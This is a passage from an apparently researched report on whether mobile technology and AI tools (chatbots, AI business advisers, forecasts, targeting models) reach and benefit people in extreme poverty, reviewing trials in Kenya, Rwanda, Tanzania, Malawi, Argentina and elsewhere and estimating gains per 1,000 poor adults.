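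Newer trials should provide better evidence. *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson 2026) describes one with entrepreneurs in Kampala. A trial in Tanzania, *The Effects of Voice-Based Digital Training and Generative AI on the Self-Employed*, compares people offered digital lessons, a voice assistant that answers questions in Kiswahili, both or neither. The assistant works on basic phones, according to Innovations for Poverty Action, and people given it could make five free calls a month for six months. The programme was due to end in July 2026, but no results from either trial seem to have appeared by early December.

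Such trials are becoming harder to run. Wani (2026), in *AI RCTs Are Booming*, points out that AI changes quickly and that more and more people already use it. The model being tested may therefore be out of date by the time the results appear, and people in the comparison group may be using chatbots too.

### How poor the Kenyan owners were

Before the trial, the average owner made a profit of 19,550 shillings a month, or about $120 at the market exchange rate. Profits ranged from about $15 a month near the bottom to $340 near the top. If a family of four lived on the average profit alone, each person would have about $1 a day. Prices are lower in Kenya than in the United States, so such a family could be above or below the $3.00 poverty line. The researchers did not measure household consumption, and many owners may have had other income or no family to support.

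In other ways, the owners were better off than most of the extreme poor. Just over half had completed college and another 37% had started it. Two-thirds were men, and their average age was 26. All of them had used Facebook, and 36% said they used ChatGPT at least once a week. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, an article by the same researchers in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that 80% had never used generative AI, which contradicts the 36% figure.

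"Low performer" here means a business in the bottom half of this sample, not a poor household. The trial therefore shows that AI advice can hurt struggling businesses, but it does not show how the advice affects the extreme poor. People with less schooling might find it harder to judge the advice, but they might also be less likely to act on it.

### A chatbot for cash recipients in Rwanda

GiveDirectly's pilot involved much poorer people. The charity gives one-time grants of about $1,000 to people in extreme poverty and lets them decide how to spend the money. In rural Rwanda, it also offered recipients a WhatsApp chatbot based on ChatGPT. Recipients could ask it about almost anything, whereas most of the farming, health and teaching chatbots in earlier trials covered only one subject.

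GiveDirectly's *The robots work at night* (2026) reports that 832 people had 21,169 interactions with the chatbot between November 2025 and April 2026, or about 25 each. These include written messages, voice notes, photos and menu taps. Many people used the chatbot during the working day, and use rose again late in the evening, when offices and clinics are closed.

Recipients asked how to run a small business, what to check when buying livestock and how to avoid being cheated by traders. They also asked why a child coughed at night, how to handle conflict with a husband or wife, and how many of their neighbours they should be wary of. GiveDirectly thinks some people found it easier to ask a machine about private matters because it would not judge them or gossip. Staff do review conversations for safety and analyse them without names, and GiveDirectly tells recipients this when they enrol.

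The chatbot handled Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's main language, inconsistently. Many people who read poorly relied on voice notes, but the voice features were often slow or unreliable. The model had much more information about the capital, Kigali, than about the villages, so it was least useful on local markets and services. Patchy internet and expensive data also made it less useful. GiveDirectly's *What 21,000 WhatsApp messages reveal about AI utility in extreme poverty contexts* adds that many recipients had no smartphone before the pilot.

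These figures show that very poor people will use a general chatbot if they have a phone and some help, but not what share will. *The robots work at night* counts 832 people who used the chatbot, while the later post gives 832 as the number GiveDirectly offered it to. Both can be true only if everyone used it. A few very active users may also have raised the average. In Kenya, users sent about 17 messages on average, roughly twice the median.

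The pilot did not measure whether the chatbot made anyone better off. GiveDirectly describes one woman, Latifah, who invested $300 in her farm and reported that her profits rose from $5 to $30 a week. We can't tell from her story how much of the increase came from the advice and how much from the money. When a reader of the charity's post doubted that a small farm could earn so much, GiveDirectly confirmed that she had reported the figures herself and that it was not collecting detailed economic data at this stage.

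### Does advice make cash go further?

GiveDirectly's working theory is that cash and information complement each other, because advice about investing is worth more to someone with money to invest. The Kenyan trial suggests that bad advice could also do more harm to someone with money to invest. One Rwandan recipient asked, "What business has quick profits?" When a reader put the same question to another chatbot, Claude, it suggested poultry farming, with returns in two to three months. The reader warned that this could be a costly mistake for a family without good housing for the birds or treatment for disease. A recipient who follows poor advice could lose much of a grant that comes only once.

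Evidence on advice from people is more encouraging. Maggio, Schaner and colleagues ran a randomized trial in rural Liberia in which some couples received a large cash grant and others received the grant plus a guided session on planning their finances together. The couples who planned together invested more of the money, and their economic outcomes were 0.16 SD better than those of couples who received only cash. But the session also increased violence between partners among couples who were at the highest risk of conflict beforehand. A trial of cash and chatbots that measured only income would miss this kind of harm. GiveDirectly's chatbot tells people who mention abuse to phone GiveDirectly's call centre, which also monitors the chatbot's conversations.

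The charity plans first to compare different instructions for the chatbot, and then to compare cash alone with cash plus the chatbot. It says it will expand the service only if economic outcomes improve. No results from the second comparison seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

Even a well-run comparison may not show whether the chatbot is worth its cost, because the gain needed to justify it could be too small to detect, as with the FarmerChat trials. If the chatbot costs $3 per person, roughly what the Kenyan adviser cost, it needs to make a $1,000 grant only 0.3% more valuable to be a better use of money than adding $3 to the grant. If GiveDirectly also had to supply a $50 smartphone, the chatbot would need to add about 5%, or less if the phone was useful in other ways.

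## Who was reached and who gained across the cases

In Kenya, AI business advice seems to have helped owners who were already doing well and hurt those who were struggling. In Bangladesh, mobile money helped the poorest families in the trial most. The table compares these and the other main cases. It leaves out tools such as FarmerChat and GiveDirectly's chatbot because nobody has yet measured their effects on people's lives. The effects in the table are in different units, so they can't be used to rank the technologies.

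| Technology | Who was in the sample | Reach and sustained use | Main effect | Who gained most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile money, Kenya | Households in areas with agents, mostly urban | 70% had a user by 2010 | Smaller losses after bad events | Bottom three-fifths by wealth, and female-headed households |
| Mobile money, Uganda | Remote rural households | 18% used it, with or without new agents | None detected | No clear gain |
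| Mobile money, Mozambique | Villagers, nearly all with a phone number | 76% used it in the first year, mostly rarely | Less hunger after shocks | Households hit by floods and other shocks |
| Mobile money training, Bangladesh | Very poor families with a relative in Dhaka | 70% used it in 13 months | Consumption up 3.6% (imprecise) | Poorest in the sample |
| Smartcards, Andhra Pradesh | Households listed for public work | Half of payments went to cardholders | Earnings from the scheme up 24% | Families who had received nothing |
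| Phone-targeted cash, Togo | Phone users in the poorest cantons | Under a third of the poorest by January 2021 | 0.06 SD across outcomes | No clear difference |
| Farming texts, Kenya and Rwanda | Phone users, mostly used to buying farm supplies | Effect faded within a season | 2 more in 100 followed the advice | No clear difference |
| Monsoon forecast, Telangana | Farmers with 2.5 hectares on average | Over 85% accepted it | Changed planting, small gain in living standards | Unclear |
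| Recorded health calls, India | Women with a phone at home by day | Nationally, 21% of pregnancies enrolled | No change in breastfeeding, some in contraception | Unclear |
| Parenting chatbot, Peru | Mothers in the rural Andes | 86% connected | 0.11 SD in child development | Unclear |
| AI Consult, Kenya | Patients at private clinics | Officers fully followed 20% of reviewed red alerts | Better notes, no clear gain in health | Not measured |
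| Laptops, Peru | Pupils in the poorest districts | 82% used a computer at school each week | None in mathematics or reading | No clear gain |
| Adaptive software, Rajasthan | Pupils in better-equipped state schools | Used in a quarter to half of lessons | 0.22 SD in mathematics | No difference by family background |
| Tutoring by phone, five countries | Children whose parents had a phone | 70–80% took part in a typical week | 0.33 SD in arithmetic | Unclear |
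| Copilot, Nigeria | Senior secondary pupils | Supervised sessions for six weeks | 0.23 SD in English | Girls and stronger pupils |
| Gemini, Sierra Leone | Junior secondary pupils | 69% spent at least 12 hours in lessons with it | 0.26 SD in mathematics | Stronger and older pupils |
| AI business adviser, Kenya | Facebook users, mostly with some college | Nearly 90% asked a question | No clear average effect | Businesses already doing well |

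Few of these samples consisted mainly of people in extreme poverty. The Bangladeshi trial and the Togolese programme came closest, while most of the others included only people with a phone, a place in school or a business.

In three of the 17 cases, people who started out poorer or had been getting nothing gained the most. In another three, all involving general-purpose chatbots, people who started out ahead gained the most. In the Mozambique case, the gains depended on who suffered a shock. In the other ten, either there was no clear gain or the researchers found no clear pattern in who gained, often because their subgroups were too small.

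### Exclusion, unequal returns and elite capture

Exclusion is the most common failure, affecting 14 of the 17 cases by a rough count that includes the national programmes that grew out of the trials. People needed a phone, a signal or a registered number in ten of these cases, and had to attend a suitable school or visit a clinic in the other four. The three exceptions are the Peruvian laptops, which the government gave to every pupil in the chosen schools; the Smartcards, because people without a card still got paid; and the Bangladeshi trial, where almost every family had access to a phone, though the trial recruited only families with a relative in the city.

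Where researchers measured exclusion, it was often large, as with Kilkari's rejected records, Togo's cash programme and Jharkhand's rations.

There is clear evidence for only the three chatbots that some users gained more than others. The true number of technologies with unequal gains is probably higher, because many subgroups were small and several trials did not measure income. The three results also concern stronger pupils and owners of more profitable businesses, who are not necessarily richer.

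These studies measured elite capture of technology's benefits in only three places: wages in Andhra Pradesh, rations in Jharkhand and mobile money agents' fees in Ghana. In each case, the benefit was money or grain, and it was handled by someone who could keep part of it.

A text message about agricultural lime offers an intermediary much less to steal. Thieves took very few of Peru's laptops, even though these were valuable and easy to carry. Capture may still be more common than the studies suggest, because few of them checked for it. The evidence therefore supports only the claim that capture recurs in public payments and agents' fees. Elsewhere, the better-off mostly gained more because poorer people were absent or could make less use of the tool. Stricter audits would not help with either problem.

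### Toyama's amplification thesis

The computer scientist Kentaro Toyama argues in *Technology as Amplifier in International Development* (2011) that technology tends to favour people who are already ahead because it multiplies what people and institutions can already do and want to do, and has no fixed benefit of its own. Suppose a program raises every pupil's learning by half. It would add nothing in a school where pupils learn nothing. In other schools, a pupil who normally gains ten points a year would gain 15, and one who normally gains two would gain three. Both would be better off, but the gap between them would grow from eight points a year to 12.

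Part of the argument is that poor people lack access because they can't pay for devices and repairs, and because companies design products for customers with money. Toyama notes that Africa has an estimated 2,000 languages, but almost all the software used there was in European languages.

The argument is strongest, however, where everyone has the same access. Toyama imagines a university researcher and a very poor farmer who each get a computer with an internet connection and 24 hours to raise money for charity. The researcher would raise far more because of better schooling, contacts and confidence. People also differ in what they want from technology. After 14 hours of manual labour, most people would rather watch a film than take a lesson, and someone whose efforts have rarely brought results has little reason to expect that studying will. Toyama blames poor schooling and circumstances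 for this, not the people themselves.

Toyama's main example is the telecentre, a public room with computers in a poor village. Supporters hoped telecentres would bring distance education and medical advice, and some wanted one in each of India's 640,000 villages. Most telecentres could not cover their running costs of about $100 a month, and many closed within a few years. Their customers were often educated young men who came for games and films. According to Toyama, the best predictor of success was a capable, motivated person who cared about the centre, though he acknowledges that the research on telecentres had limited rigour.

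Several newer results fit the thesis. Laptops in Peru did not improve mathematics results in schools where teachers had no guidance on using them. Khan Academy raised scores in India once schools organised its use. In Kenya, stronger and weaker businesses received similar advice, but it seems to have helped only the stronger ones.

Defenders of the thesis can make it fit almost any result, for example by crediting a capable school when poor pupils gain a lot and blaming a weak one when they gain little. It is easier to test the narrower prediction that, among people who use the same technology, those with more capacity gain more.

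### Where poorer or weaker users gained more

That prediction fails in several cases. Adaptive software in Rajasthan raised weak and strong pupils' scores by about the same number of points, whereas a multiplier would have raised the strong pupils' scores more. M-PESA protected poorer families after bad events but had no clear effect on richer ones. In Heath and Riley's trial in Tanzania, the women who had started with the least say over money gained the most from repaying loans by mobile phone.

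In Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, Toyama accepts that the mobile money service M-PESA raises incomes in some rural areas because migrants send money home more often. He says the technology amplified an existing wish to support relatives. This is reasonable, but it does not explain why the poorest families in the Bangladeshi trial gained most.

The Smartcards challenge Toyama's argument more directly. The reform in Andhra Pradesh raised workers' earnings, apparently at the expense of corrupt officials, although Toyama gives corrupt bureaucrats as an example of a situation that no amount of technology will turn around. He could reply that the state government wanted to stop the theft and was able to run the reform, so the technology amplified its intentions. Similar checks failed in Jharkhand, where the dealers stayed in place, and this gives his reply some support.

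Each successful design dealt with a problem that was worse for poorer or weaker users, such as expensive transfers, stolen wages or lessons far above a pupil's level. Each also left users with few difficult decisions. Mindspark chose each pupil's exercises, a Smartcard needed only a fingerprint, and trainers in Bangladesh guided families through their first transfers. But the AI business adviser left owners to work out which of its suggestions would lose money.

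In Sierra Leone, stronger pupils gained far more than weaker ones from lessons with Gemini, even though teachers led the lessons.

This explanation comes from comparing trials after the fact, and the trials differed in many other ways. The best direct evidence for it is the Rajasthan trial, in which weaker pupils learned more when the software matched exercises to their level.

### What happened when women received phones

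In *The economic impact of mobile phone ownership*, Roessler et al. (2021) ran a randomized trial among women in Tanzania to test whether giving poor people a phone is enough to help them. Over 13 months, smartphones raised households' yearly consumption per person by 20% compared with the group that got nothing. The gains came through women's own control and use of the phones.

*Can Access to Smartphones Bridge the Digital Divide in Sub-Saharan Africa?* (M'Bale and Wright, 2022) reports that the trial assigned 1,352 women to receive a $65 smartphone, an $18 basic phone, $18 in cash, or nothing until the second year. Household consumption averaged $2.59 a day, and both kinds of phone raised it by $12 to $20 a month, mainly because women used them for small businesses and mobile money. *An Experimental Analysis of the Economic Impact of Women's Smartphone Ownership* (Bhattacharya et al., 2024)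 estimates that the smartphones' benefits were more than twice their cost.

These gains are very large for one device, but using it may not account for all of them. The cash group received much less than a smartphone was worth, so the trial could not separate the effect of the technology from the effect of owning something valuable. If $2.59 was the whole household's daily consumption, a woman who sold her phone for $65 could have paid for about a third of the 20% gain. Only 34% of the women given smartphones still had them at the end, and 26% had no phone at all.

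Several of the same researchers ran a follow-up in Malawi with a fairer comparison. In *Smartphone Ownership, Economic Empowerment and Women's Property Rights*, Roessler, Kumar and colleagues (2023) recruited 1,500 married women without a phone around the city of Blantyre. They assigned the women by lottery to receive a smartphone and training, the same with their husbands present, about $70 in cash (the value of the smartphone), or nothing.

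After nine months, the cash had produced more consistent economic gains than the smartphones. Women who got cash had more savings and higher household consumption than the comparison group, and many had put money into trading. Among women who got smartphones, household consumption rose when husbands attended the training, while women trained alone had larger gains in their own weekly income. Roessler and colleagues warn that this difference may be due to chance.

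The phones improved women's digital skills more than the cash did. BIGD's *Closing the Mobile Gender Gap*, a summary from a research institute in Bangladesh, reports that nearly three years later, women given smartphones scored 0.46 SD higher on an index of digital skills than women given nothing. In the cash group, the women's skills hardly improved, while their husbands' did. This is similar to elite capture, though not the same, because a benefit given to one person went partly to someone with more power.

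The executive summary of *Smartphone Ownership, Economic Empowerment and Women's Property Rights* (2023) reports that 27% of the women still had the original smartphone after 32 months and 20% had a basic phone instead, which leaves more than half with no phone. The phones were lost mainly to battery failure, water damage and breakage, not to husbands taking them or women selling them. Lack of access was an obstacle for these women, but giving them a phone once was not enough, because a family that could not afford the first phone will often be unable to replace it.

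### Mobile internet coverage and poverty

Studies of network coverage test access on a much larger scale and include any benefits to people who don't go online themselves. *The Welfare Effects of Mobile Broadband Internet* (Bahia, Castells and colleagues, 2020) matched the locations of nearly 5,000 Nigerian households with maps of 3G and 4G signals. Between 2010 and 2015, 3G coverage grew from 21% to 57% of the population. The paper compared how consumption changed in households that gained a signal and in those that did not.

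After at least a year of coverage, consumption was about 6% higher and the share of households in extreme poverty, then set at $1.90 a day, was 4.3 percentage points lower. After two years, that share was 6.9 points lower. Bahia, Castells and colleagues did a similar study in Tanzania (*Mobile Broadband Internet, Poverty and Labor Outcomes in Tanzania*, 2021), and Masaki, Granguillhome Ochoa and Rodríguez-Castelán did one in Senegal.

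| | Nigeria | Tanzania | Senegal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2010–2016 | 2008–2013 | 2011–2018 |
| Consumption with coverage | About 6% higher | 7–11% higher | 14% higher |
| Where gains were larger | Rural areas | Urban areas | Urban areas |
| Which households gained more | Poorer ones, with no clear gain for female-headed ones | Poorer, less educated and female-headed ones | Male-headed and younger ones |

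In Nigeria and Tanzania, poorer households gained more in percentage terms, contrary to what Toyama predicted for mobile phones. But the three studies disagree about whether villages or cities gained more and whether households headed by women gained more than others, so coverage may not favour the same groups everywhere. Even within Tanzania, the new jobs went mainly to younger, more skilled men.

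As with M-PESA's agents, phone companies may have expanded first in places that were about to grow anyway. In Nigeria, consumption had not been rising faster in places that were about to get coverage, which makes this less likely there. The Senegalese result is only an association. Four of the eight researchers on the Nigerian study worked for GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, although a journal later published the study as *The welfare effects of mobile broadband internet* (2024).

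It is also unclear how coverage raised consumption so quickly. In Nigeria, the share of adults working or looking for work rose only after two years, and wage employment rose only after three. Food prices did not change. Mobile money is an unlikely explanation, since only 2% of Nigerian adults used it in 2014.

Together with the phone trials, these studies suggest that access can help poor people even without special training. They do not show that people without phones benefited, because the average for a covered area can rise even if its poorest residents gain nothing.

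### AI and the gap between more and less educated workers

Toyama argued that technology cannot replace missing skills. Generative AI may replace some of them, because it can analyse a problem and write the answer. For *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues ran a randomized experiment with 1,174 adults in Argentina in late 2025. Participants read an email from an imaginary boss about a struggling business, studied a short report, and wrote a reply that explained the problem and proposed a solution. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an assistant based on GPT-4.1.

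| | Less educated | More educated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score without AI | 0 SD | 0.55 SD | 0.55 SD |
| Score with AI | 1.24 SD | 1.38 SD | 0.14 SD |
| Later questions without AI, for those who had not used it | 0 SD | 0.30 SD | 0.30 SD |
| Later questions without AI, for those who had been offered it | 0.17 SD | 0.37 SD | 0.20 SD |

AI helped everyone and closed about three-quarters of the gap between the more and less educated participants. When participants then answered questions about the same problem without AI, the less educated group kept a small part of its gain but was again clearly behind. The more educated group used the assistant somewhat better, giving more specific instructions and copying less of its output wholesale.

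The tasks were very different, which may explain why this result looks like the opposite of the Kenyan one. The researchers had already loaded the report into the Argentine assistant, so participants did not have to describe the situation. The written reply was also the final product, and 64% of those who used the assistant submitted text copied in full from it. A Kenyan shopkeeper had to explain her business, choose among suggestions and carry one out with her own money. AI may therefore narrow gaps when it can complete the task, and widen them when the user has to supply the facts and judge the advice.

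Cruces and colleagues cite several workplace studies in which AI helped weaker workers most. In one, customer-support staff resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, with gains of 30–34% among the least experienced or skilled. But this pattern does not hold for all office work. Another study, of more than 160,000 software developers, found gains mainly among the experienced.

The participants in Argentina were also far from extreme poverty. Survey companies recruited them, and all had a personal computer and at least a high-school diploma. "Less educated" meant having completed less than half of a degree or other course after high school, and 68% of that group had used AI before. The experiment shows that AI can help a high-school graduate catch up with a university graduate on a writing task, but it did not test what AI does for people who never went to school or who weed fields for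 a living.

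## How much AI could reach the poorest, and by which channels

The participants in Argentina had computers, but few people in extreme poverty do, so what the poorest gain from AI depends first on how it reaches them. They might use a chatbot themselves, or see a nurse or extension officer who uses an AI tool. A government might use AI to forecast the monsoon or decide who receives cash. AI could also affect them indirectly, through jobs, prices, and new drugs or crops.

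### Who uses AI now

In the first half of 2025, 22.9% of working-age people in the Global North and 13.1% in the Global South used generative AI, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). By the second quarter of 2026, the shares were 28.8% and 16.2%, according to Microsoft figures reported in 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The gap grew from 9.8 to 12.6 percentage points, but the northern rate was about three-quarters higher than the southern one in both periods. As with income, whether the South is falling behind depends on whether one measures the gap in absolute or relative terms.

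AI use is much lower in the poorest countries than across the Global South, which includes many middle-income countries. The World Bank reports that by April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, compared with 0.7% in low-income countries. Only about a quarter of people in low-income countries use the internet, so fewer than two in every 1,000 people there had adopted it. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) shows that use has grown fastest, in relative terms, in the least developed countries, but gives no totals. Even a tenfold rise since April 2025 would mean that less than 2% of people in low-income countries use ChatGPT.

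Microsoft's estimates for poor countries are higher than the World Bank's. Its *AI Diffusion Report* puts use in some of the least developed countries at "below 10%". The World Bank's figure comes from website traffic and may miss people who use an app. But Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) notes that Microsoft gives some countries a regional average because it has too little data on them. Neither estimate separates poor people from better-off people in the same country.

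The early users were probably not typical of their countries. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) analysed 686,722 conversations from 2024 with Microsoft's free Copilot chatbot. Schoolwork was the most common use in most countries, and its share was larger in poorer countries. This suggests that many users in poor countries were students. OpenAI's data suggest that men are heavily overrepresented among users in Mali, Bangladesh and the Democratic Republic of Congo.

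### Language and the price of a question

Language models work best in languages with a lot of text online. Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025) found in *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* that 9.9% of working-age people used AI in countries whose main language has little such text, compared with 21.3% elsewhere. After they adjusted for income, electricity, internet access and age, the difference attributable to language was 2.1 percentage points (range 0.4 to 3.8), or about a fifth of the gap.

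Language probably matters more for the poorest. Misra and colleagues gave each country a single main language and classed Chad and the Democratic Republic of Congo as well served, presumably because of French, which many villagers there do not speak. Daepp and Slaughter found that Copilot's users in Africa and Asia wrote in English far more often than their countries' languages would suggest, especially where AI handled the local language badly. People who know no English may not have used Copilot at all.

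For people with a smartphone, AI can be much cheaper than the web. Björkegren's *Could AI Leapfrog the Web* studies 529 teachers in Sierra Leone who sent 40,350 questions to a chatbot on WhatsApp over 17 months, or about one a week each. The researchers entered the same questions into Google's Sierra Leonean site. The average web page used 3,107 times as much data as an AI answer. Including the cost of running the model, an AI answer was 87% cheaper than a search result; in a later version of the study, the saving was 98%. Only 2% of the web pages came from Sierra Leone. Other teachers, who did not know which answers came from AI, rated the AI's as more relevant, helpful and correct. The comparison did not measure whether pupils learned more.

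The Center for Global Development's *SMS Charges May Be Inhibiting the Use of AI* estimates that about a billion people have phones without active internet service. A company pays a median of $5.33 to send them 100 text messages, with prices ranging from 8 cents in Ghana to almost $45 in Pakistan. These charges make up 98% of the cost of an AI text service, even with what was then a frontier model. A regulatory cap on the charges could therefore lower the cost far more than cheaper AI would.

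### A chatbot on the poor person's own phone

Very poor people will use a chatbot if they have a phone and some help, as GiveDirectly's pilot in Rwanda showed. Trials that measured outcomes had mixed results. Peruvian toddlers gained a little from a parenting chatbot, while struggling Kenyan businesses seem to have lost money after getting AI advice. In a randomized trial in 40 Kenyan health facilities, cited by the World Bank, mothers who used the PROMPTS chatbot learned more and sought care more often. None of these trials measured consumption among extremely poor adults, which is the most important gap in the evidence on this channel.

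Several companies now offer AI on basic phones. The phone company MTN has an assistant, Miss Baza, that answers voice calls in four languages, according to TechAfrica News' *Today's Bulletin* (2026). GSMA's *Voice-First Generative AI for Impact* (2025) describes a similar service that Viamo, which provides information by phone, tested in Zambia. In Sierra Leone, the phone company Africell runs AfriGPT, which answers text messages and has over 6,000 interactions a day, according to a project description on the Oxford Internet Institute's page *Johanna Barop*. The number of daily users may be lower, since one person can have several interactions. The AfriGPT project plans randomized experiments, but no trial results for any of the three services seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

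### Tools for teachers, nurses and extension officers

A worker who uses an AI tool can help people who have no phone and cannot read. Pupils in Sierra Leone learned more mathematics in lessons with Gemini, though the weakest gained little. Kenyan clinicians wrote better notes with AI Consult, but their patients were not measurably healthier. The Ethiopian trial of FarmerChat for extension officers has no reported results yet.

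Much of the other evidence concerns accuracy. The World Bank mentions Nuru, a phone app that works offline and diagnosed diseased leaves better than extension officers did. It also mentions Cough Against TB, an Indian tool that screens for tuberculosis from the sound of a cough and correctly flagged nine in ten people. These results do not show how often farmers could then buy the treatment or patients could get the drugs.

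AI tools can also fail in ordinary working conditions. One tool that screens for eye damage from diabetes rejected more than 20% of the images nurses took, because the lighting in the clinics differed from the lighting in its training images.

 

### Forecasts and targeting models

A household served by a back-end tool may need neither a phone nor any skill with AI. Governments in lower-income countries already use AI mostly in this way, for decision support, maps and early warnings, according to the World Bank. Most of these systems are predictive AI, which forecasts an outcome or assigns a score instead of writing text.

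The cases support two uses, forecasting and targeting aid. Farmers in Telangana changed what they planted after hearing a monsoon forecast, and Togo's phone model identified more of the poorest than geographic targeting did. But a targeting model only changes who gets the money. If a programme like Togo's could pay 290 of 1,000 phone users, the model would identify about 136 of the 290 poorest at the accuracy measured there. The two geographic methods would identify 113 and 96. Using the model would therefore get cash to 23 to 40 more of the poorest, and the same number of less poor people would go without.

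For most back-end tools, nobody has measured what the public gains. Kenya's courts use AI to assign more than 10,000 cases a year to over 1,500 mediators. This has helped reduce a backlog, but the World Bank does not report whether poor litigants got quicker or fairer settlements.

### Jobs, remittances, prices, and new drugs and crops

The World Bank estimates that generative AI could automate 4.5% of existing jobs in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2% in high-income ones. The exposed jobs are mostly in offices and call centres, where few of the extreme poor work. Their relatives in the city might work there, and if they lost their jobs, families that depend on their remittances would lose income too. But the Bangladeshi migrants who sent money home worked largely in manual jobs such as garment making, which today's AI affects less. There seems to be no study of how AI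 affects remittances to poor families.

AI could lower some prices and raise others. If forecasts raise harvests, food may become cheaper, which helps landless labourers but hurts farmers with a surplus to sell. The World Bank warns that AI could raise energy costs and worsen electricity shortages.

New drugs and crops developed with AI might eventually matter most, because a child can benefit from a vaccine without her family owning a phone, but this channel also has the least evidence. The World Bank notes that a company that discovers medicines faster with AI may still have to wait for human trials. A clinic then has to stock the drug. For new crops, a seller has to bring the seed to the village at a price a poor farmer can afford.

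### An estimate for 1,000 adults in extreme poverty

The reach formula gives a rough estimate of how much AI might do through the first three channels. The trials took place in different countries and mostly among better-off people, so the ranges below are wide and some inputs are only proxies.

1. **The adults.** All 1,000 live in a low-income country and consume $1.95 a day each.
2. **Chatbot, reach.** A quarter of people in low-income countries use the internet. If the poorer half go online at half the rate of the better-off half, 17% of them do, and at a quarter of the rate, 10%. The high value, 59%, assumes a voice service that works on any phone and speaks everyone's language.
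3. **Chatbot, sustained use.** After 30 days, 8% of ParentText's users were still active in Malaysia and 1% in the Philippines. The high value, 39%, is the share of women answering Kilkari's first calls who were still enrolled at the end.
4. **Worker's tool, reach.** The middle value assumes that 60% of adults see a health worker, a share borrowed from the estimate about preventable deaths, and that 32% of clinics have reliable internet, as rural African schools do. Together these give 19%. An offline tool would need only electricity, which 68% of the schools have, so reach would be 41%. The low value is for farm advice. A Kenyan officer responsible for 5,000 farmers who saw ten new ones a week would meet about 10% in a year, and with internet at 32%, reach is 3%.
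5. **Worker's tool, sustained use.** Health workers in Kano followed about a third of the AI's suggestions. Penda's officers fully followed 20% of the red alerts reviewed, and at least partly followed 77%.
6. **Forecast, reach.** Three-quarters of the adults are rural, and all of those farm. The government has a working number for between 21% of them, as with Kilkari, and 59%, the share with a phone. The middle value is 40%.
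7. **Forecast, sustained use.** In Indian surveys, between 31% and 52% of farmers reported changing their plans, with 39% in the 2024 pilot.
8. **Effect per user.** Each person who uses the tool or receives its benefit consumes 2% more, close to what the Telangana estimates imply. The range runs from nothing to the 7.5% that active mobile money users' families gained in Bangladesh.

| | Chatbot | Worker's tool | Forecast by text |
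|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 17% (10–59%) | 19% (3–41%) | 30% (16–44%) |
| Sustained use | 8% (1–39%) | 33% (20–77%) | 39% (31–52%) |
| Adults who benefit, out of 1,000 | 14 (1–230) | 63 (6–316) | 117 (50–229) |
| Total gain per day, if each gains 2% | $0.50 | $2.40 | $4.60 |

The forecast ranks first on the middle estimates, but the ranges overlap so much that the order could be wrong. If the three gains added up, they would total about $7.50 a day, or 0.4% of the $1,950 that these people together consume each day. The estimate leaves out other family members, who would share in a household's gain, and the price of phones and data.

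The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others at their middle values.

| Total gain per day when only this changes | Chatbot | Worker's tool | Forecast by text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | $0.30–1.80 | $0.40–5.30 | $2.40–6.70 |
| Sustained use | $0.07–2.60 | $1.50–5.70 | $3.60–6.10 |
| Effect per user | $0–2.00 | $0–9.20 | $0–17.00 |

Sustained use matters most for the chatbot, while the effect per user matters most for the other two channels. The effect per user is also the least certain number, because no trial has measured how much any of these AI tools adds to the consumption of extremely poor people. A chatbot's effect could even be negative, as it seems to have been for weaker businesses in Kenya.

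A small average gain can still be worth paying for. A forecast that brought in $4.60 a day would be worth about $1,700 a year, and texting 300 farmers would cost about $8 at the Indian programme's price.

### What better models would change

Most of the trials tested models much weaker than current ones. A current model would probably give better advice and so help each user more. More people might also keep using it because its conversation would suit them better.

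AI models are also getting better at languages other than English. Microsoft reports that on a general knowledge test in Japanese, GPT-3.5 answered about 50% of questions correctly and GPT-4o about 80%. On a harder test, GPT-5 did slightly better in Japanese than in English. The share of people in Japan using AI then grew by about a third between the first half of 2025 and early 2026. But nearly everyone there already had a phone and electricity, and there is plenty of Japanese text online. Misra and colleagues argue that for languages without much online text, there is no substitute for collecting more of it.

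Voice could make the largest difference because people without internet access could use it. If every poor adult with internet access kept using a perfect chatbot, it would serve 170 of the 1,000, while a perfect voice service on basic phones could serve 590. The Center for Global Development expects that making such calls cheap enough will take time.

The other 410 have no phone of their own, and a better model would not change that. Even a perfect answer can achieve less when there is no way to charge a battery, a maize farmer cannot afford the spray the crop needs, or a clinic has no medicine. AI can save a nurse time by drafting her notes, but it cannot examine a child in a village that has no nurse.

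### The World Bank's claim of a century in a decade

The World Bank (2026) is much more hopeful, arguing that AI could let developing countries "do in a decade what might otherwise take a century". It reasons that poor countries have too few doctors, agronomists and capable officials, and that training enough of them takes generations, whereas AI can quickly put some of their knowledge within reach of millions of people. Countries can also adapt existing models without paying billions to build their own. The Bank recommends "small AI", which does one narrow job and can run offline or through a basic phone.

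Its case for predictive AI in government offices is particularly strong, because one agency can improve a forecast for millions of farmers at once, and none of them has to write a good question or spot a bad answer. The forecast also did best in the estimate above under the middle assumptions.

However, the Bank's best-known example, the Telangana forecast, is weaker evidence for AI than it looks. The Bank describes the forecast as an AI system, but the forecast in the trial came from a statistical method. The trial supports giving farmers good forecasts, and AI helps only to the extent that it makes forecasts better, earlier or available in more places.

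The claim about a century is also hard to test, because the Bank does not define what it means by progress. If it means incomes, and incomes would otherwise grow by 1% a year, a century's growth would multiply them by 2.7. Fitting that into a decade would take growth of over 10% a year, and no trial found gains close to that. If it means access to expert advice, the claim is more plausible, but advice is only one of the things poor people lack.

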